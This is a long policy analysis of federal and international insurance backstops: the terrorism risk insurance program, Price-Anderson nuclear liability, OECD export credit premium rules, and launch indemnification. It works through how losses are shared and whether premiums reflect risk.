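1. Insurers that sell the eligible kinds of commercial property and liability policies must offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as their cover for other losses. The Act does not set the price, and customers can generally refuse the offer.
2. After an attack, the Treasury secretary decides whether to certify it as terrorism. The attack must have caused at least $5 million in losses, and no court can review the decision.
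3. The government pays only if insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in that year. This threshold is the program trigger.
4. Each insurer first bears a deductible equal to 20% of its eligible premiums from the previous year.
5. Above the deductible, the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20%.
6. Neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible pays for losses beyond $100 billion a year.

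An insurer with $1 billion in eligible premiums has a deductible of $200 million. If an attack leaves it with $500 million in insured losses, it pays the deductible plus a fifth of the remaining $300 million, or $260 million in all. The Treasury pays the other $240 million.

The insurer pays nothing in advance for that promise. Its deductible depends on the premiums it collects, not on where its customers are. An insurer of Manhattan skyscrapers has the same deductible as an insurer of Nebraska warehouses that collects the same premiums, although the Manhattan insurer is much more likely to need federal money.

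The Treasury has never certified an attack, so the program has never paid a claim. Insurers collected $73.2 billion for terrorism cover from 2003 through 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. They presumably charged much of that to cover the losses they would have to bear themselves after an attack.

### From an attack to a surcharge

The rules for recoupment depend on how much private insurers pay after an attack. The threshold for 2026 is $58.7 billion, the three-year average of all insurers' combined deductibles, according to the U.S. Treasury's *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2026 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2025). If private insurers pay less than this, the Treasury must collect 140% of federal payments up to the threshold. It may choose to recover payments above the threshold through a surcharge of at most 3% of premiums a year.

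Every year the Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined attack. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to run a similar exercise for AI. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, and attack a large cloud provider with malware. The table adds up the Federal Insurance Office's published estimates, which leave out small insurers and liability claims.

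| Who pays at first | Amount |
|---|---|
| Insurers, within their deductibles | $4.99 billion |
| Private reinsurers, within the deductibles | $3.52 billion |
| Insurers, above their deductibles | $0.64 billion |
| Private reinsurers, above the deductibles | $0.58 billion |
| Federal government | $4.85 billion |
| Total insured loss | $14.58 billion |

The total loss is well below $58.7 billion, so the Treasury would have to recover 140% of its $4.85 billion, or $6.8 billion. Eligible premiums were $327 billion in 2025, so the surcharge would total about 2.1% of one year's premiums, or roughly 1% a year if the Treasury spread it over two years.

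Under the Code of Federal Regulations, each insurer applies the Treasury's percentage to its premiums. A hardware wholesaler in Boise that pays $20,000 a year for commercial insurance would owe about $415. A data center operator in Ashburn that pays $2 million would owe about $41,500, the same share of its premium. The wholesaler would owe the money even if it had turned down terrorism cover and could not have claimed anything.

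However, the Treasury can vary the surcharge between lines of insurance and between areas, according to the Congressional Research Service, though nobody knows yet whether it would. Congress chose a more rigid system for nuclear power, in which every reactor owes the same charge after an accident.

In the Ashburn case, taxpayers would end up ahead, but they could lose money in a much larger attack. Suppose insured losses reach $90 billion, of which private insurers pay $40 billion and the government $50 billion. The Treasury must recover only the $18.7 billion between $40 billion and $58.7 billion, for which it collects $26.2 billion at the 140% rate. It can choose whether to recover the rest. If private insurers had paid $58.7 billion or more, the Treasury would not have to recover anything. For the very largest attacks, free federal cover is therefore mainly a subsidy from taxpayers, while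 for smaller ones it is a cross-subsidy among policyholders.

The estimates also suggest that the cross-subsidy might go largely to big companies. Many of them own a *captive*, an insurer set up to cover its owner's risks. Captives collected about 5% of eligible premiums in 2025 but would receive 46% of the federal money in the Ashburn scenario, or $2.2 billion. Under a uniform surcharge, their policyholders would repay about $360 million. In the previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, captives received 98% of a much smaller federal payment. Their deductibles are probably low compared with the losses they cover, because a captive can insure a very valuable property for a modest premium. But two imagined attacks cannot establish the average pattern.

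### Private insurers charge by location

The insurers that receive this free reinsurance vary their prices for terrorism cover by state. According to the Federal Insurance Office, when insurers charged for the cover in 2025, it made up between 1% and 1.5% of the total premium in the cheapest states and 3% or more in the most expensive. Policies accounting for about 31% of premiums included it at no extra charge.

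Prices vary more between types of policy. Most businesses get terrorism cover as part of a broader policy, at an average of $27 per $1 million of cover in 2025. Policies that cover only terrorism cost $554 per $1 million, about 20 times as much, and mainly serve organizations that insurers consider likely targets. Insurers can also limit their exposure by declining to insure particular buildings.

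Insurers thus price the part of the loss they keep according to risk, while the government covers the rest free, whatever the risk. Free federal cover probably also narrows the differences in what insurers charge, since they have less reason to charge a likely target more for losses that the Treasury will mostly pay.

### The argument over a premium in advance

Some economists and budget analysts think the government should charge insurers for its cover before an attack. Taxpayers would then be paid for bearing the risk of a very large loss. A premium that varied with risk would also give businesses a reason to protect their buildings or put them somewhere safer.

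Insurers, property owners and lenders prefer the present system. In comments to the Treasury in 2026, the insurance broker Aon asked for a long extension with no changes to the program's core financial structure. The Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism, which represents industries including commercial real estate and banking, also submitted comments, described in *Business Coalition Submits Comments to Treasury on TRIA Effectiveness Review* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Support for S. 4395, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act* (2026) endorsed a bill that changes only the program's expiry date.

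One objection to charging a premium is that nobody can calculate it. Unlike a hurricane, a terrorist may pick another target if the first has guards. Past attacks are therefore a poor guide to future ones, and protecting one building can increase the danger to its neighbors.

The Ashburn scenario shows how uncertain a fair premium is. An actuarially fair premium for the federal share would be about $49 million a year if such an attack came once in 100 years, and $970 million if it came once in five. Those premiums equal 1.5% and about 30% of what insurers have collected for terrorism cover in an average year. The United States has had no attack that costly in the 24 years since the program began, so once in five years looks far too pessimistic. But at a steady rate of once in 20 years, the chance of going 24 years without such an attack would still be more than a quarter.

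This is a good reason to distrust any precise premium, but a weaker reason to charge nothing. Private insurers know no more about terrorists' plans than the government does, yet they charge for their share. Investors have priced the risk too. In 2019 Pool Re, the British government-backed terrorism reinsurer, sold investors a £75 million bond that passes some of its losses to them. But the federal share is harder to price because it includes the most extreme losses.

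Opponents also fear that a premium would raise prices and lead businesses to drop their terrorism cover. The share of policies that included terrorism rose from 27% in 2003, the program's first full year, to about 60% by 2006. Aon credits the program with cutting the price of terrorism cover for property by about 80%. The lower price probably contributed to the rise, since fading memories of September 11 should have reduced demand in those years.

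More recent figures suggest that price is only part of the explanation. Between 2018 and 2025, the share of insured property value with terrorism cover fell from 75% to 41%, although the cover stayed cheap. Some of that drop may be from businesses moving to other types of insurer. A small premium might therefore have little effect on how many businesses buy cover. A premium that put most of the cost on likely targets could have a much larger effect, and they are the most likely to need help after an attack.

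The third dispute is whether free federal cover crowds out private reinsurance. A private reinsurer cannot easily sell cover that the government provides for free. In 2006 the Treasury estimated that private reinsurers could provide $6 billion to $8 billion of terrorism cover. For 2023, insurers other than captives reported $76.6 billion of reinsurance against a single terrorist loss. About three-quarters of it was for the 20% share they bear above their deductibles. The two figures measure different things, so the true growth may be smaller. Still, private reinsurance grew when the government stopped covering part of the risk, as the crowding-out argument predicts.

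Reinsurers also had more money to commit, since their capital grew by nearly 85% between 2014 and 2025. But they still offer little cover for nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attacks, even for losses the program leaves to private insurers. Free federal cover is probably displacing some private reinsurance for conventional attacks, but there may be little to displace for these other kinds.

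### Higher deductibles, but never a premium

Congress has reduced the government's exposure over time without charging for what remains. The 2005 extension introduced the program trigger. The 2007 extension barely changed the initial split of losses, but it sped up recoupment and set the recovery rate at 133%, which later rose to 140%. In 2015 Congress raised the trigger from $100 million to $200 million, phased in over five years, and cut the federal share from 85% to 80%. The 2019 extension changed almost nothing, but private insurers' share has kept growing because deductibles rise with premiums. Without a vote in Congress, the threshold for mandatory recoupment also rose from $48.5 billion in 2024 to $58.7 billion in 2026.

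A larger deductible is politically easier than a premium because it lets members of Congress say they are protecting taxpayers without adding a federal charge to anyone's bill. The Treasury also doesn't have to price terrorism risk, because each insurer decides what to charge for the extra risk it takes on. Insurers accept larger deductibles up to a point, but the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies warned in 2026 that a much higher one would make terrorism a "bet the company" risk for all but the largest insurers.

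Those who would pay the surcharge have less reason to organize than developers and lenders, who could lose projects if cover disappeared. The Boise wholesaler faces a charge of a few hundred dollars that may never come. The program also has supporters far from the big cities. About 68% of the property value insured under it in 2025 was outside the 26 metropolitan areas that the Treasury tracks. Senator Mike Crapo of Idaho co-sponsored the Senate bill and said the program had made cover more affordable in his state, according to his office's *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*. Terrorism insurance has not divided Republican senators by geography, as flood insurance premiums did.

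### The 2026 extension

The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend the program through 2034. Its bill would also raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million starting in 2029 and require the Treasury to give more notice while it considers whether to certify an attack. The Senate passed its own version by unanimous consent on September 28, with the same extension and no other changes. Neither bill would charge a premium for the federal cover.

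Hemenway (2026) noted in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* that lawmakers have to agree on one version of the measure. Newsroom America reported on December 7 that the House had scheduled a vote on a terrorism insurance bill for that week.

Insurers want the extension settled well before the program expires at the end of 2027, because a one-year policy sold during 2027 will run into 2028. The coalition of policyholders told the Treasury that when past extensions came late, insurers added clauses canceling terrorism cover if the program lapsed. The program lapsed for 12 days in 2015.

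## Nuclear power: the same charge for every reactor

The charge for a nuclear accident is more rigid than the surcharge for a terrorist attack. If an accident at any US plant does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every large reactor in the country owes an equal share of the rest, no matter how safely its owner runs it.

### Federal cover for a new industry

In the 1950s, electric companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could bring enormous claims. Insurers, who had never offered any other US industry more than $15 million of liability cover, formed a pool that could offer $60 million. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added up to $500 million of federal indemnity, a promise to pay claims that the insurance did not cover. The Act also capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, the sum of the two. Congress wanted to make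 money available for victims and to remove a deterrent to private investment, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

Operators paid the government a yearly fee for this promise, based on how much heat the reactor could produce. The fee schedule is still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements*, and its top rate is $30 per thousand kilowatts. At that rate, a reactor producing 3 million kilowatts of heat would pay $90,000 a year for $500 million of cover. That fee would be actuarially fair if the chance of a full payout were about 1 in 5,600 a year.

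Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, correctly objects that such a fee could have encouraged operators to reduce risk only by choosing a smaller plant. A larger reactor does pose more risk because it holds more radioactive material, but a well-run plant and a badly run plant of the same size paid the same fee. The fee was a flat rate per unit of size, like the premium the FDIC charged banks until 1993.

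In 1975 Congress began to replace federal indemnity with coverage funded by the industry. Each large reactor would owe a retrospective premium after a major accident, so every new reactor reduced the amount taxpayers had to guarantee. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the industry's coverage passed $560 million, and federal indemnity effectively ended for large reactors. Private insurance supplied $160 million of the coverage, which implies a retrospective premium of about $5 million per reactor. Today's maximum premium is more than 30 times as high, before adjusting for inflation.

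### Paying for a $5 billion accident

The present system has three layers.

1. Each plant site carries $500 million of private liability insurance.
2. If claims exceed that, each large reactor owes an equal share of the excess, up to $158.026 million per accident. It pays no more than $24.714 million of this in any one year. If the money still falls short, each reactor can owe a further 5%, or about $7.9 million.
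3. Congress decides whether to pay for any remaining damage. The law does not specify where that money would come from, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

The second layer has 95 members. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* lists 94 operating reactors and a shut-down reactor at San Onofre in California that still belongs to the pool. Together, the first two layers could provide about $16.3 billion, which is also the legal limit on liability for a single accident.

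Suppose that an accident causes $5 billion of damage to the public.

| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| The plant's private liability insurance | $500 million |
| All 95 reactors, first year ($24.7 million each) | $2.35 billion |
| All 95 reactors, second year ($22.7 million each) | $2.15 billion |
| Congress | nothing |
| Total | $5 billion |

Owners owe a total of about $47 million for each reactor, including the one that had the accident. A company with 20 reactors owes $947 million, even if all of them are unusually safe.

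The yearly limit protects owners from a sudden bill, but victims may have to wait because collecting the full $158 million from each reactor would take seven years.

No US accident has come close to using the second layer. The worst, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the plant's own insurance. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan caused more than $200 billion of damage. The two layers would cover about 8% of a loss that large.

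The second layer also depends on having many reactors in the program. Each reactor that leaves reduces the potential cover by about $166 million, and the number of operating US reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020. At the same charge per reactor, an industry with four reactors would have only $664 million of cover from this layer.

### Different rules for small reactors

The equal charge applies to reactors that can produce at least 100 megawatts of electricity. The Code of Federal Regulations treats some groups of reactors at one site as a single reactor, provided that each produces no more than 300 megawatts and the group no more than 1,300. Four 300-megawatt reactors would therefore owe one charge between them at a single site but four at separate sites.

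Smaller reactors owe no retrospective premium, and the government still indemnifies them for up to $500 million. Many of them must carry private insurance equal to $185 per kilowatt of heat multiplied by a population factor, which ranges from 1 in thinly populated areas to 2 in the most crowded. A reactor producing 200,000 kilowatts of heat would need $37 million of insurance in a remote place and $74 million, the maximum, near a large city.

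This formula sets the amount of cover, not its price. Even so, federal rules consider the people living near a small reactor but ignore them when dividing the cost among large reactors, which could do far more harm.

### What an operator gains by being careful

Suppose an operator reduces the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident at its reactor by 1 in 10,000. The expected cost to the second layer falls by $450,000 a year, but the operator's own expected payment falls by only 1/95 of that, or about $4,700. A company that owns 20 reactors would save about $95,000 a year, so large owners have more reason to be careful than small ones.

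The retrospective premium therefore gives operators very little reason to invest in safety, but they have other reasons. An accident can destroy a plant worth billions of dollars, and cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers paid for public claims. The NRC also inspects every plant and can shut one down.

### How large is the public subsidy?

The equal charge shifts costs among operators, while the limit on liability shifts them to the public. Arceneaux and colleagues describe the public cost of the Act as negligible because the government no longer indemnifies large reactors. That reasonably describes what the government has spent, but it leaves out the value of protection against damage above $16.3 billion.

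Estimates of that value differ widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year per reactor under the rules Congress had adopted in 1988. In 2008 CBO estimated it at about $600,000.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows how often an extreme accident will happen. Arceneaux and colleagues give a 5% chance of a core-damage accident over ten years, apparently for all US reactors together, or about 1 in 19,000 per reactor each year. If every such accident did $200 billion of damage, the uncovered $184 billion would be worth about $9.8 million a year per reactor. If only one in a hundred were that bad, the figure would be about $98,000. Three Mile Island damaged its reactor's core and cost the public very little, so the first assumption is much too pessimistic, but one accident isn't enough to determine the right figure.

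Estimates also depend on what would happen without the limit. A company would in theory owe the full $200 billion, but it would go bankrupt long before paying it. Trout (2024) notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that a company's solvency usually limits its liability anyway. On this view, the Act's cap reduces victims' compensation by less than it appears to, and the shared layer gives them money that a bankrupt operator could not.

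In 2024 Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065, which is far longer than any recent extension of terrorism or flood insurance. A long extension reassures investors who expect to run a reactor for decades, but it also gives Congress fewer occasions to reconsider the equal charge.

### Where nuclear premiums do vary

Private insurers charge different plants different prices for the first $500 million of cover. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the only pool that sells this insurance, considers a reactor's type, size, location, containment and operating history. Size and location usually matter most, so other things being equal, a large reactor near expensive property and many people costs more to insure than a small one in the countryside. ANI also raises or lowers each reactor's premium based on how its record compares with those of all the others.

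The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. ANI holds about three-quarters of each premium in reserve for ten years, then refunds what is left after the whole industry's losses. In 2018 it refunded 92% of the reserve premiums from 2008. When a decade passes without large claims, a careful operator therefore shares the reward with every other operator.

This insurance makes up only about 3% of the $16.3 billion, but it is the part operators are most likely to use. In 2019, ANI charged every reactor a flat $30,000 for administering the second layer and covering possible defaults.

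Premiums for insurance against damage to the plant itself may also vary by safety record. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of this cover at each site, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its customers, provides it.

NEIL has access to confidential assessments of its members. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island, to raise safety standards above the legal minimum. Teams of INPO staff and employees of other plants inspect each plant, and INPO then gives it an overall numerical score. NEIL requires its members to join INPO, according to Trout, and the members have authorized INPO to share its reports with NEIL.

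INPO writes in its chapter of NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that its evaluation results "also affect member insurance rates." The chapter does not give a formula or say how large the effect is, so the effect could be anything from a token discount to a strong incentive.

Losing membership in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would be a harsher penalty than a higher premium. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) warned that suspension, which INPO had never needed to impose, would limit a company's ability to get insurance.

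Regulators keep bank ratings secret mainly to prevent runs. INPO says it keeps its reports secret because plant employees will talk frankly about problems only if outsiders cannot use what they say. Members may not use the reports to gain an advantage over competitors, and they avoid using them in lawsuits. Secrecy may well make the inspections more honest, but, as with banks, outsiders cannot check whether a badly run plant pays more.

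Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) can also charge members after a large loss, but unlike Price-Anderson, it caps the charge at a multiple of each member's premium. Its *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001) for the South Texas Project set a premium of $1,323,600 and a maximum retrospective charge of five times that amount, $6,618,000. NEIL may now charge up to ten times a member's yearly premium, though it has never done so, according to Business Wire.

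Under that rule, a plant with a $1 million premium could owe $10 million after a loss, and a plant with a $2 million premium could owe $20 million. If the original premiums reflect risk, so do the later charges. NEIL also requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral, so that they can pay those charges. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a mutual could help insure frontier AI developers too.

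### Why the shared charge stayed equal

The Act's stated purposes include encouraging "the development of the atomic energy industry." That goal explains why Congress provided cheap cover and limited liability in 1957. It explains equal charges less well, because a risk-based charge that raised the same total would have helped the industry about as much on average. A risk-based charge would also have made the riskiest plants less attractive to build, which is an argument for it.

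Scarce data is a better explanation, though not a complete one. Only one US nuclear accident has led to large public claims, and insurers told the NRC that they have to rely on judgment because they cannot calculate the risk from past losses. For a separate policy that covers workers' claims, ANI charges a flat premium, $67,000 per reactor in 2019, because it sees no clear way to distinguish one site from another. But for public accidents, it believes it knows enough to charge different plants different premiums.

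An equal charge is also simple. After an accident, victims need money quickly, and an equal split leaves operators little to dispute except the size of the total bill. If charges depended on a safety score, an operator facing a $100 million bill would have reason to challenge its score in court. But NEIL avoids much of this problem by fixing each member's share before any loss occurs. Congress could do the same, or at least base charges on reactor size and nearby population, as the formula for small reactors does.

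Another argument is that a shared bill encourages operators to police one another. If the operator that had the accident paid the whole bill, its competitors would have less reason to care how well it ran its reactor. INPO says the industry supports its work because companies recognize that one company's actions affect all the others. Its inspections can have serious consequences. Trout cites a case in which INPO helped get a utility's chief executive dismissed by sharing warnings the company had ignored.

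However, the timing suggests that the shared bill was not the main reason for this policing. Congress introduced the retrospective premium in 1975, but the industry did not create INPO until after the Three Mile Island accident, which cost the second layer nothing. Other operators had more to fear from tougher regulation and a loss of public trust than from the shared bill, and the same is probably true today. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 93% of the time and sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour brings in about $326 million a year in revenue. If regulators shut it down for a year after an accident elsewhere, the lost revenue would be about 13 times the maximum yearly retrospective premium.

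The industry's record improved after INPO began work. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no such shutdowns. INPO was not the only cause, since the NRC also tightened its rules and owners earn more when their plants run reliably. INPO's inspections have also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that corrosion had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel, and INPO concluded that the plant had paid too little attention to safety.

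Even if sharing the cost of an accident encourages operators to watch one another, the shares need not be equal. An operator that would owe $30 million for a competitor's accident has a reason to watch that competitor, just as one that would owe $47 million does.

The equal charge has probably lasted mainly because so little money is at stake in an ordinary year. With a 0.5% yearly chance of core damage somewhere in the country and a cost of $5 billion per accident, each reactor's expected payment would be about $237,000 a year. A reactor half as risky as the average would overpay by about $118,000, less than 0.04% of the yearly revenue in the example above. The true overpayment is probably much smaller, because many core-damage accidents would cost far less than $5 billion. Owners of safe plants therefore have little reason to demand a risk-based charge, which owners of risky plants would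 have good reason to resist.

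## Export credits and space launch: cheap cover as industrial policy

Congress kept nuclear liability cover cheap partly to promote nuclear power. Governments also use cheap insurance to help companies that sell abroad or launch rockets. For exports, however, a group of mostly rich countries has agreed on minimum premiums that rise with risk.

### Reasons to charge too little

A company that sells turbines to a foreign power plant may wait ten years for full payment. *Export credit insurance* pays the company, or the bank that financed the sale, if the buyer defaults. More than 90 governments run about 117 export credit agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank of the United States* (2026). The US agency, EXIM, supports a sale when private lenders won't finance it on acceptable terms or when a foreign government is backing a competitor.

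Suppose a domestic turbine maker is bidding for an order, and a fair premium for insuring the buyer's debt is $8 million. The maker will lose to a foreign rival unless its offer becomes $3 million cheaper. It expects a profit of only $1 million, so it won't cut its price that far. But the work would train engineers and sustain suppliers, which is worth $4 million to other domestic companies. If the government charges $5 million for the insurance, taxpayers expect to lose $3 million, and the maker and the other companies together gain $5 million.

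This is the best case for underpricing, because the benefits go to companies that have no say in the bid. A government may also want to keep an industry that it would need in a war and could not rebuild quickly.

A less respectable motive is to hide a subsidy. A $3 million grant appears in the budget at once, but the cost of cheap insurance may not appear until a buyer defaults, perhaps under another government. Leonard and Zeckhauser cite the 1979 US guarantee of loans to the carmaker Chrysler. The fee barely covered the cost of negotiating the deal. The guarantee fund still showed a small surplus, even though taxpayers faced a large possible loss.

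Cheap insurance is open to several objections even when the motive is good. A discount on a premium is worth most when the buyer is likely to default, so it steers exporters toward bad debtors, who may not be the buyers whose orders train the most engineers. A grant could target the training directly. Governments also find it hard to measure benefits like training, and every industry claims to provide them. Leonard and Zeckhauser observed that US steel and car workers, whose industries had been especially successful at winning trade assistance, earned more than most of the working class.

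Subsidized exports also do not necessarily create jobs overall. In *Subsidization of East-West Trade Through Credit Insurance and Loan Guarantees*, Kohler and Fisher (1983) used a simple model of the economy to show that whether export subsidies raise production and employment depends on the size of the subsidy and on how strongly foreign demand responds to price.

### The race to undercut

The turbine example also assumed that the rival's government would do nothing. If that government cuts its own premium by $3 million, the rival wins the order, as it would have without any subsidies. The rival's taxpayers have then given $3 million to the foreign buyer, and neither country has gained an order. Each government still has a reason to cut its premium if it expects the other to.

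The World Trade Organization's agreement on subsidies bars governments from selling export insurance at premiums too low to cover a program's long-term operating costs and losses. But a program can pass that test while undercharging for risky buyers if it overcharges for safe ones. It can also take decades to learn whether premiums were high enough.

The *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026), from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, limits the terms on which governments can support exports with repayment periods of two years or more. It excludes weapons and farm commodities. The Arrangement took effect in 1978 as a "Gentlemen's Agreement" and now has eleven participants, counting the European Union as one. The European Union has made it binding on its own members.

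The OECD's *Evolution of the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) describes how the participants added minimum premiums in stages. In 1997 they agreed on minimums for the risk of lending to each country and its government, but agencies still had a lot of freedom with private buyers. The US Ex-Im Bank reported in the early 2000s that the government rate was the floor for all buyers in a country, and that OECD rules did not strictly govern how much more a riskier company should pay. A 2010 agreement closed that gap by adding a charge for the buyer's own risk. In 2016 the participants agreed on stricter rules for rich countries, where agencies now generally have to compare their premiums with market prices.

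### How to calculate a minimum premium

The OECD places countries in categories from 0 (negligible risk) to 7 (highest risk), using a statistical model and a review of political and other risks. Each agency then rates the buyer. For an ordinary loan in categories 1 to 7, with no more than 95% of it insured, the minimum premium as a percentage of the loan is:

(*a* × *T* + *b* + *c* × *T*) × share insured ÷ 0.95

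*a* and *b* depend on the country, *c* depends on the buyer, and *T* is the length of cover in years. *T* equals the repayment period plus half the time the bank takes to pay out the loan, since the full amount is not at risk while the loan is being paid out.

Suppose a bank lends $100 million to a company in a category 5 country. The bank pays out the loan over two years and the company repays it over seven, so *T* is 8. The company is rated B+, well below investment grade, and the agency insures 95% of the loan.

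1. The published values for category 5 are 0.74 for *a* and 0.75 for *b*. The country's risk therefore adds 0.74 × 8 + 0.75, or 6.67%.
2. The value of *c* for this buyer is 0.246. The buyer's risk adds 0.246 × 8, or about 1.97%.
3. The total is 8.64%, so the agency must charge at least $8.64 million if it collects the premium up front.

The table changes one feature of the loan at a time.

| Loan | Minimum premium |
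|---|---|
| Original loan | $8.64 million |
| Borrower is the country's government | $6.67 million |
| Country is in category 2, buyer in the equivalent class | $3.65 million |
| Agency insures 80% | $7.27 million |
| Agency insures 100% | $9.43 million |
| Borrower repays over 14 years | $14.14 million |

Insuring the last 5% of the loan raises the premium by about 9%, because the full formula adds a surcharge for cover above 95%. The surcharge may exist because a bank with nothing at stake has less reason to check whether the buyer can pay.

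The OECD's minimum premiums for eight-year cover range from about 1% of the loan to almost 13%, a much wider spread than in the FDIC's current schedule for small banks. The OECD also publishes every country's risk category. This reveals less than publishing a bank's rating would, because lenders to governments can already consult public credit ratings.

The formula does not depend on how much a government wants the order, but agencies have some discretion over the buyer's rating. If two competing agencies rate the same buyer differently and cannot agree, the stricter one may adopt the more generous rating.

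### Have premiums covered the losses?

Business at OECD's *Towards a More Coherent and Competitive Export Finance Framework* (2026) adds up the agencies' cash flows since 2009 in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit based on several major currencies. The agencies collected SDR 87.9 billion in premiums, paid SDR 44.9 billion in claims, and spent SDR 13.5 billion on operations. That left a surplus of SDR 29.5 billion before counting money recovered from defaulting buyers.

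Business at OECD, which represents companies in OECD countries, cites the surplus as a reason to cut premiums by 15% for environmental and social projects. Based on these figures, the agencies as a group appear to have met the WTO's test, but the minimum premiums may not have caused the surplus, and some agencies may have lost money. A public agency can also cover its costs while charging less than a private insurer would.

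Results for individual agencies can swing widely too. Austria's agency had a net outflow of SDR 270 million in 2006 and a net inflow of SDR 190 million in 2009 (OECD, 2024).

### Lower minimums in 2023

In July 2023 the participants raised the longest standard repayment term to 15 years, from 8.5 years for rich OECD countries and 10 years for others, and allowed up to 22 years for some climate projects and nuclear plants. They also cut minimum premiums for long loans to buyers rated below investment grade, by 1.8% for each year of cover beyond ten, up to 15%.

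The 14-year loan in the table has 15 years of cover, so it gets a 9% discount. Without the 2023 change, its minimum premium would have been $15.54 million instead of $14.14 million. An agency has the most to lose on the longest loans to weak borrowers. The discount might correct an earlier overcharge, but the participants also wanted their exporters to be more competitive.

Changes since then have been narrower. New rules on aircraft premiums took effect in April 2026, according to the OECD's *New ASU Text Relating to the Median Credit Spreads (MCS) Provision* (2026). But the participants began a second round of broader reform talks in 2026. Global Trade Review's *Rearranging export finance* (2026) reports that G7 finance ministers urged in May that the talks finish quickly, citing competition from countries outside the OECD. There appears to be broad support for easier terms for critical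 minerals, whose processing China dominates.

### Competitors outside the agreement

China is not a participant in the Arrangement, so its agencies may charge less than the minimum. EXIM's *Report to the U.S. Congress on Global Export Credit Competition* estimates that they provided about $23.5 billion of medium- and long-term export credit in 2025, nearly all of the $24.1 billion provided outside the Arrangement. The report puts credit under the Arrangement at $98.5 billion, but the OECD counts only $58.1 billion, so the exact shares are uncertain.

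According to EXIM, the share of export credit outside the rules fell from about 42% in 2016 to 20% in 2025. This makes it harder to argue that Chinese agencies are driving everyone else to abandon the minimums. However, EXIM had to estimate China's figures because the Chinese agencies did not answer requests for data. It also found that Chinese state-owned companies and banks had taken over some of the agencies' role, and the totals exclude their financing.

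Governments inside the Arrangement can also avoid its pricing rules by supporting an overseas investment, or by lending to a foreign buyer without formally requiring it to buy their country's goods. EXIM counted $74.6 billion of such support worldwide in 2025, a large part of it from China. Some agencies now offer "semi-tied" loans, which require no specific export but are supposed to benefit the lender's economy. *Will OECD governments avoid the path towards a new credit war* warns that growing use of finance outside the rules could restart the race among governments to undercut each other.

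The Arrangement lets participants match better terms from a competitor, even one outside the agreement. Business at OECD complains that the procedure is hard to use in practice. In 2019 Congress told EXIM to create a program that could fully compete with Chinese offers. EXIM's authority to operate expires on December 31, 2026, unless Congress renews it, and its chairman has cited foreign competition as a reason for renewal.

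### Free cover for rocket launches

The United States has promised since 1988 to pay for some of the damage that a commercial rocket might do to the public. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, estimates the *maximum probable loss* from each one. This estimate determines how the cost of an accident would be divided.

1. The launch company must have insurance, or show that it can pay, up to the maximum probable loss. PolicyRisk's *Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements* summarizes the statute, which caps this requirement at $500 million for claims by the public and $100 million for damage to government property.
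2. The government can pay public claims above the required insurance, up to $1.5 billion plus inflation since January 1989, according to PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*. Consumer prices have risen about 2.7-fold since then, so the limit is now roughly $4 billion. Congress must still approve the money.
3. The launch company is responsible for anything beyond that.

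The required insurance varies with risk. If the FAA estimates a maximum probable loss of $50 million for a launch from a remote coast and $300 million for one near a city, the company launching near the city has to buy six times as much cover, but neither company pays for the government's layer.

That layer is worth very little by the FAA's standard. Federal regulations define the maximum probable loss to the public as the largest loss with at least a 1-in-10-million chance of occurring on a given launch. Unless the $500 million cap applies, the chance of needing federal money should be less than 1 in 10 million. Even if every such accident used up the full $4 billion, the government's expected cost would be less than $400 per launch.

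The FAA's estimate may be wrong. The GAO has urged the agency to review its method, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Urges FAA Update Methodology For Third Party Launch Indemnification*. But even if the true chance were a thousand times higher, the expected cost would be $400,000 per launch, which is small next to the tens of millions of dollars a large rocket launch typically costs.

*Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years* (Satellite News, 2004) quotes an Aerospace Industries Association official as saying that without such risk-sharing the industry "would probably wither." Because one huge claim could bankrupt a launch company, the government has a reason to offer cover, but a much weaker reason to offer it for free. If the FAA's estimates are even roughly right, launch companies could easily afford a fair premium.

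Congress has repeatedly renewed the promise, sometimes for only a year. A defense bill extended it from September 2025 to September 2028, according to SpaceNews. Short renewals give Congress regular chances to start charging for the promise, but it has never done so.

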